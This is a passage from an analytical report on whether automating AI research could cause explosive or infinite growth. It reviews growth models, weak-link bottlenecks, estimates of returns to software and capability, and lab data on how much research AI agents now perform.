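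Ord describes a similar calculation that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes chips faster, and that chips twice as fast let them do it in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's version ignores the growing difficulty of improving chips. Allowing for it, with β at 0.2, only moves the date to about 4.7 years, according to a new calculation from Ord's account and Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Solomonoff's version also leaves out more serious physical constraints, including the money, factories and time needed to manufacture a new generation of chips.

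The strong link also covers only a small part of what researchers do. Most discoveries, such as those in medicine or materials, don't improve the software that AI researchers run on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models the indirect effects. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A weak link from most discoveries to better AI researchers therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it makes one depend more on software and chips.

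### Shorter generations

If each human generation were 25% more skilled than the last, skill would grow by 0.9% a year, because a generation takes about 25 years. The same gain per generation would give growth of 25% a year if a generation took one year, and 144% if it took three months. Shorter generations can thus make growth very fast while the growth rate stays constant over time.

Ord shows that the usual equation for explosive growth makes reaching infinity look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately contributing to the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can do any research. If that always takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite too.

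Suppose capability starts at 1 and each year's gain equals the square of its current level. In the continuous version, capability becomes infinite after one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The growth rate keeps rising, so this is explosive growth in the sense used here, but capability never becomes infinite.

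Ord proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up to more than any fixed limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Adding a single unit of capability per round is then enough. If instead the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years and infinitely many take forever. No gain per round, however large, can make up for that. How quickly the rounds get shorter therefore matters much more than the size of each improvement.

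A narrow range of the continuous equations can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of capability growing in proportion to A × log(A), which might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one is slightly more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from. When each round of improvement takes time, increasing returns normally produce this kind of growth.

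Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. If generation times reach a minimum and each generation still brings the same percentage gain, growth accelerates for a while, settles at a much higher constant rate, and eventually slows as capability approaches some limit.

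Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time for the most advanced language models, one part of the cycle, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also finds that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, so the lengthening should stop around 2027. The trend shows that better AI has not automatically meant shorter generations, though developers may have been able to work faster, since they chose longer runs to get more training out of their chips.

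Progress that stays finite could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a path to infinity.

### Research problems that AI does not remove

AI researchers would still use up the easiest ideas first. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

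How fast ideas get harder to find can matter more than how much of the research machines do. In one version of Jones's 2021 model, growth explodes once the share of research tasks that machines perform reaches β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks would be enough. But with β at 3, his value for the American economy, even full automation of research would not cause an explosion. It would raise long-run growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grew by 1% a year. Jones adds that automating the production of goods as well would strengthen the effect.

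Adding researchers may also stop helping beyond some point. Growth models usually assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however much effort there already is. Trammell thinks this is implausible. Even if every engineer alive joined a robot factory's design team, the factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes, because someone would still have to identify, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI experiments have the same problem, since some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers could not avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many possible models.

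In Trammell's model, effective research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate. If the methods improve as fast as the effort grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

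Trammell believes that coordination rarely limited research in the past, because researchers themselves were scarcer. If so, economists cannot estimate the coordination limit from the history of human research. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, but he expects that to produce a large one-time gain, after which coordination could still limit research.

Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments could prevent an explosion even where his conditions hold. More efficient software would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but not necessarily more experiments for them to learn from.

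### Weak links in the rest of the economy

Jones and Tonetti apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so having plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest tasks are the "weak links" that limit output. Jones illustrates this with desktop computers, which give people access to 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s but have not made anyone 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

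Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines could perform some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − share of those tasks in GDP))^(s/(1−s))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of GDP | Gain at s = 0.3 | Gain at s = 0.5 | Gain at s = 0.75 |
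|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

These gains are surprisingly small when s is low, but they exclude any effect on research, which Jones and Tonetti's full model includes. In that model, new ideas make machines better, so firms hand more tasks to them and output rises. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas.

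They run the model at two speeds. In one, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they estimate for American private business since 1950, 3.6% a year. By their formula, 1% more ideas then eventually raises output per person by about 2.9%. With γ at one-third, the extra output leads to 0.95% more ideas, just short of the 1% that an explosion requires. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. (The model's eventual growth rate is 19% a year, but the economy approaches it extremely slowly.)

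In the other case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, by 9.5% a year relative to people. The same 1% then leads to about 2.06% more ideas. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

If people always had to do 5% of tasks, unlimited machine output on the other 95% would multiply income by about 3.6. Human capital would then limit long-run growth again, because growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night.

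The slower path rests on some fragile measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. That minimum would fall to 0.1 if automation had happened half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that research in the model improves productivity across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. In the model, more ideas lead to more research only by raising the output of the whole economy. A shortage of carers for dementia patients therefore slows AI research, though it would hardly slow a real AI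 laboratory. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, but admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

Davidson and colleagues do model separate research sectors, and find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also expects less severe constraints on growth than Jones and Tonetti do. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than in even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

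Jones and Tonetti's argument is more convincing for income than for AI research. Care work could hold down measured growth for decades while software improves rapidly, because an AI laboratory needs few of the economy's essential tasks. But it does need chips, electricity and experiments, and any of those could be its weak link.

### More researchers or better ones

The common models of AI research also treat the quality and number of researchers as interchangeable. In the models Ord examines, AI can already do research as well as a person, and progress means running more of these AI researchers on the same chips. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was worth more than adding researchers.

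Better researchers could be especially valuable where adding more researchers no longer helps. Trammell lists making each AI system more intelligent, including improving its judgement about which research to pursue, as a separate way to speed up progress. A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, which helps even if nobody can coordinate a larger team. In the idea production function, this would appear as a high weight θ on researcher quality alongside a low λ.

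The lower bound holds only if AI can do all the research that people do. Adding copies of an AI does not solve problems that are beyond it, as in Tadepalli's example of first-year students and Alec Radford. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, and if capability improves alone, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

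Nobody has a good scale for measuring how much better one AI researcher is than another. Lucas's definition of skill can't be applied when no number of weaker researchers can match a stronger one. The same progress can also look quite different on different scales. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

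Whether capability grows without limit depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without the system becoming generally more intelligent. For example, the average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite once a system gets every such task right, even if it cannot do other kinds of research at all.

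## Estimates of whether better AI researchers would speed up their own improvement

When AI systems do all the research on their own software, the loop condition reduces to γ > 1, which means a 1% rise in research input must make the software more than 1% more efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated γ, which they called the returns to software, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). γ is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on the software doubles.

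Suppose AI researchers run on a fixed set of chips, never duplicate each other's work, and take a year to double the total amount of research done so far. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If the returns to software are 1, software efficiency has doubled, so the researchers work twice as fast and the next doubling also takes a year. If the returns are 2, they work four times as fast and the next doubling takes six months. If the returns are 0.5, it takes about 17 months, and progress slows.

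### Returns to software

Eth and Davidson divided the growth rate of efficiency in several kinds of software by the growth rate of research input. They used training efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to the same performance. Several of their figures come from a survey summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which notes that few frequent measurements of software research exist. Tadepalli, who compares the published estimates, gives their range as 1 to 4.

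Others have made similar estimates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) looked at both vision and language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

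| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

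Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies wholly above it.

These numbers are less informative about the quality of AI researchers than Eth and Davidson's definitions suggest. Eth and Davidson count a system as more capable when it learns new tasks or gets better at tasks it could already attempt, and as more efficient when it reaches the same level with less computing power. A better AI researcher is therefore a gain in capability, but data on training efficiency measure savings in computing power. Using those data to predict an explosion means treating a better researcher as equivalent to some number of researchers that need less computing power. Tadepalli objects to this, using the example of Alec Radford.

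### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI can already do all AI research. Tadepalli starts earlier, with a fixed number of human researchers, a fixed stock of chips, and a set of research tasks of which AI can do only some. AI's share of the tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the result depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks.

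Two limits apply to the amount of research in this model. It can't exceed the work of the human researchers plus the work of the AI researchers that the chips can run. It also can't exceed a ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do:

ceiling = number of people × (1 / human-only share)^(1/(1−s))

Here s is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 because a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest.

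The table applies Tadepalli's equations to a hypothetical laboratory with 100 human researchers and s = 0.5. It shows total research, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same amount without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers | 10,000 researchers | 100,000 researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
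| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 | 9,251 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 92,584 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, making it a hundred times as efficient raises research by only 10%, because people are already the bottleneck. If the available chips can run only 1,000 AI researchers, raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same researchers are spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares greater efficiency to population growth among AI researchers, whose number is otherwise fixed.

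This gives two conditions for an explosion. Let e be the percentage by which 1% better AI technology raises research output per unit of computing power, and m the percentage by which it shrinks the human-only share of tasks:

efficiency returns = λ × e / β

capability returns = λ × m / ((1−s) × β)

Both have to be above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines whether progress speeds up. When tasks are easier to substitute for each other (a higher s), a shrinking human-only share raises the ceiling by more, which makes the capability condition easier to meet.

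### How fast efficiency is rising

Nobody can observe e, λ or β separately, but Tadepalli shows that efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the one closest to what the growth model requires, which measures the cost of running an AI model rather than training it. The last column, calculated for this report, shows what each estimate would imply alone.

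| Evidence | Growth of efficiency per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train vision models to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

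The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

At 1.07, progress does accelerate, but slowly. Each doubling of total research takes about 5% less time than the one before, and after ten doublings the next would still take 62% as long as the first. At 2.52, each doubling takes about a third as long as the last, and at 0.45 it takes 46% longer. (These figures use the simple example above and assume that capability is not the bottleneck.)

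The lowest estimate may deserve more weight than Tadepalli gives it. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without individual innovations. Nearly all of the efficiency gain they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The explosion in Tadepalli's model has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so gains that arose because developers kept using more computing power might stop.

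The choice of research input affects the estimate as much. If the computing power used in experiments counts as an input alongside staff, research input has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, which by the same arithmetic would put the returns at 4.4. Tadepalli uses the experiment-based figure as the top of his range for input growth. He doesn't use the sector-wide figure, even though ideas spread between companies and some efficiency gains came from outside the leading laboratories.

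The data also cover different periods, as he acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012.

### How fast AI is taking over research tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share AI can do from the length of the tasks it can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, and this has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the human completion times for METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training.

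When s is 0.61, capability returns are 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Doubling total research then shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

Capability returns look comfortably above 1, but the estimate of how work is spread across long tasks depends on 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted it to all tasks over one hour, capability returns would be 1.4. Setting s to zero, so that tasks cannot substitute for each other, has about the same effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5.

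Using a task's length to measure its difficulty is a deeper problem with the method. A senior researcher can reject a bad line of research in a minute, and that may be harder for AI to do well than a day of programming. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much of the work that distinguishes good researchers from average ones.

### What the simulations show

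Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws of all six inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

His finding about which condition is harder to meet is more robust, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

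Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed because he thinks chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over short periods. His results therefore exclude any speed-up from buying more chips and any bottleneck from experiments.

If AI writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli's model also treats the improvement only as a gain in efficiency, because it assumes that a larger amount of adequate work can substitute for excellent work within a task. An AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions would therefore count only as cheaper at that task. Tadepalli notes that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasters consider important. His estimates could be too low for this reason.

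### Comparing the human and AI loops

The efficiency condition has the same form as the loop condition for people, γ × θ × η > 1. For the United States between 1950 and 1993, the left-hand side was about 0.12, even assuming that new ideas caused all the growth in skill. Tadepalli's 1.07 is about nine times as large. Both numbers are ratios of percentage changes, so they have no units, but they describe different things. The human figure measures ideas by the productivity of a whole economy and skill by years of schooling. The AI figure measures how much computing power one kind of software needs for a fixed result. The ratio therefore does not mean that AI researchers improve nine times as easily as people, though the gap is too large to come from measurement differences alone.

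The historical evidence is also a better test of the human number than of the AI number. In the United States, researchers were already using their improved skills and their number was growing, yet the growth of ideas did not accelerate, which rules out a human loop above 1. This argument doesn't work for AI because the loop was barely operating in the years Tadepalli studies. He divides efficiency growth by staff growth alone, on the grounds that AI did little of the research, so his 1.07 is a projection of what would happen if the loop were operating.

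The estimate also assumes that staff quality stayed constant, as Charles Jones assumed about scientists. If AI tools had raised each staff member's productivity by 20% a year, research input would have grown faster than headcount, and efficiency returns would fall to about 0.88. If rapid hiring had instead lowered average quality by 10% a year, they would rise to about 1.2. These calculations are not Tadepalli's, but they show that modest changes in researcher quality can move the estimate across the threshold.

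### What AI agents do in research now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, without help, agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

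A success rate measures whether an agent completed a task that a researcher had already judged worth doing. An earlier publication with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, reports that researchers still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, which is evidence of growing capability in Tadepalli's sense. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the quantity of work time, and it can't be converted into Lucas's effective workforce without knowing how much an agent accomplishes in a day.

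OpenAI also found that each researcher was running more experiments, but its computing power had grown too. It expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the share of research that AI does. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (2026) divided the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken it over. They published only aggregate shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so Tadepalli could not use their data.

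A laboratory that tracked such a share over time could check the capability estimate directly. In Tadepalli's formula, if software again gets 46% of the credit, capability returns are above 1 only if the human-only share shrinks by more than about half each year. His central estimate of 3.45 implies that it shrinks by about 92% a year. Both rates are new calculations from his inputs. Measuring the human-only share by the work people still do would overstate it, since they keep some tasks that AI could handle, but a fall of 92% a year should be easy to detect.

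Even a good measure of AI's share of the work would not show how good the results were. A more direct test would be to have a model invent a training method and compare the gain with that of a human method the model had never seen. If the model had already seen the human method, a high score might only reflect recall. Such a test would measure the value of an idea that nobody had specified in advance, which completion rates do not capture. As long as only people can supply such ideas, people set the ceiling in Tadepalli's model, and cheaper AI researchers can bring a laboratory closer to that ceiling without raising it.
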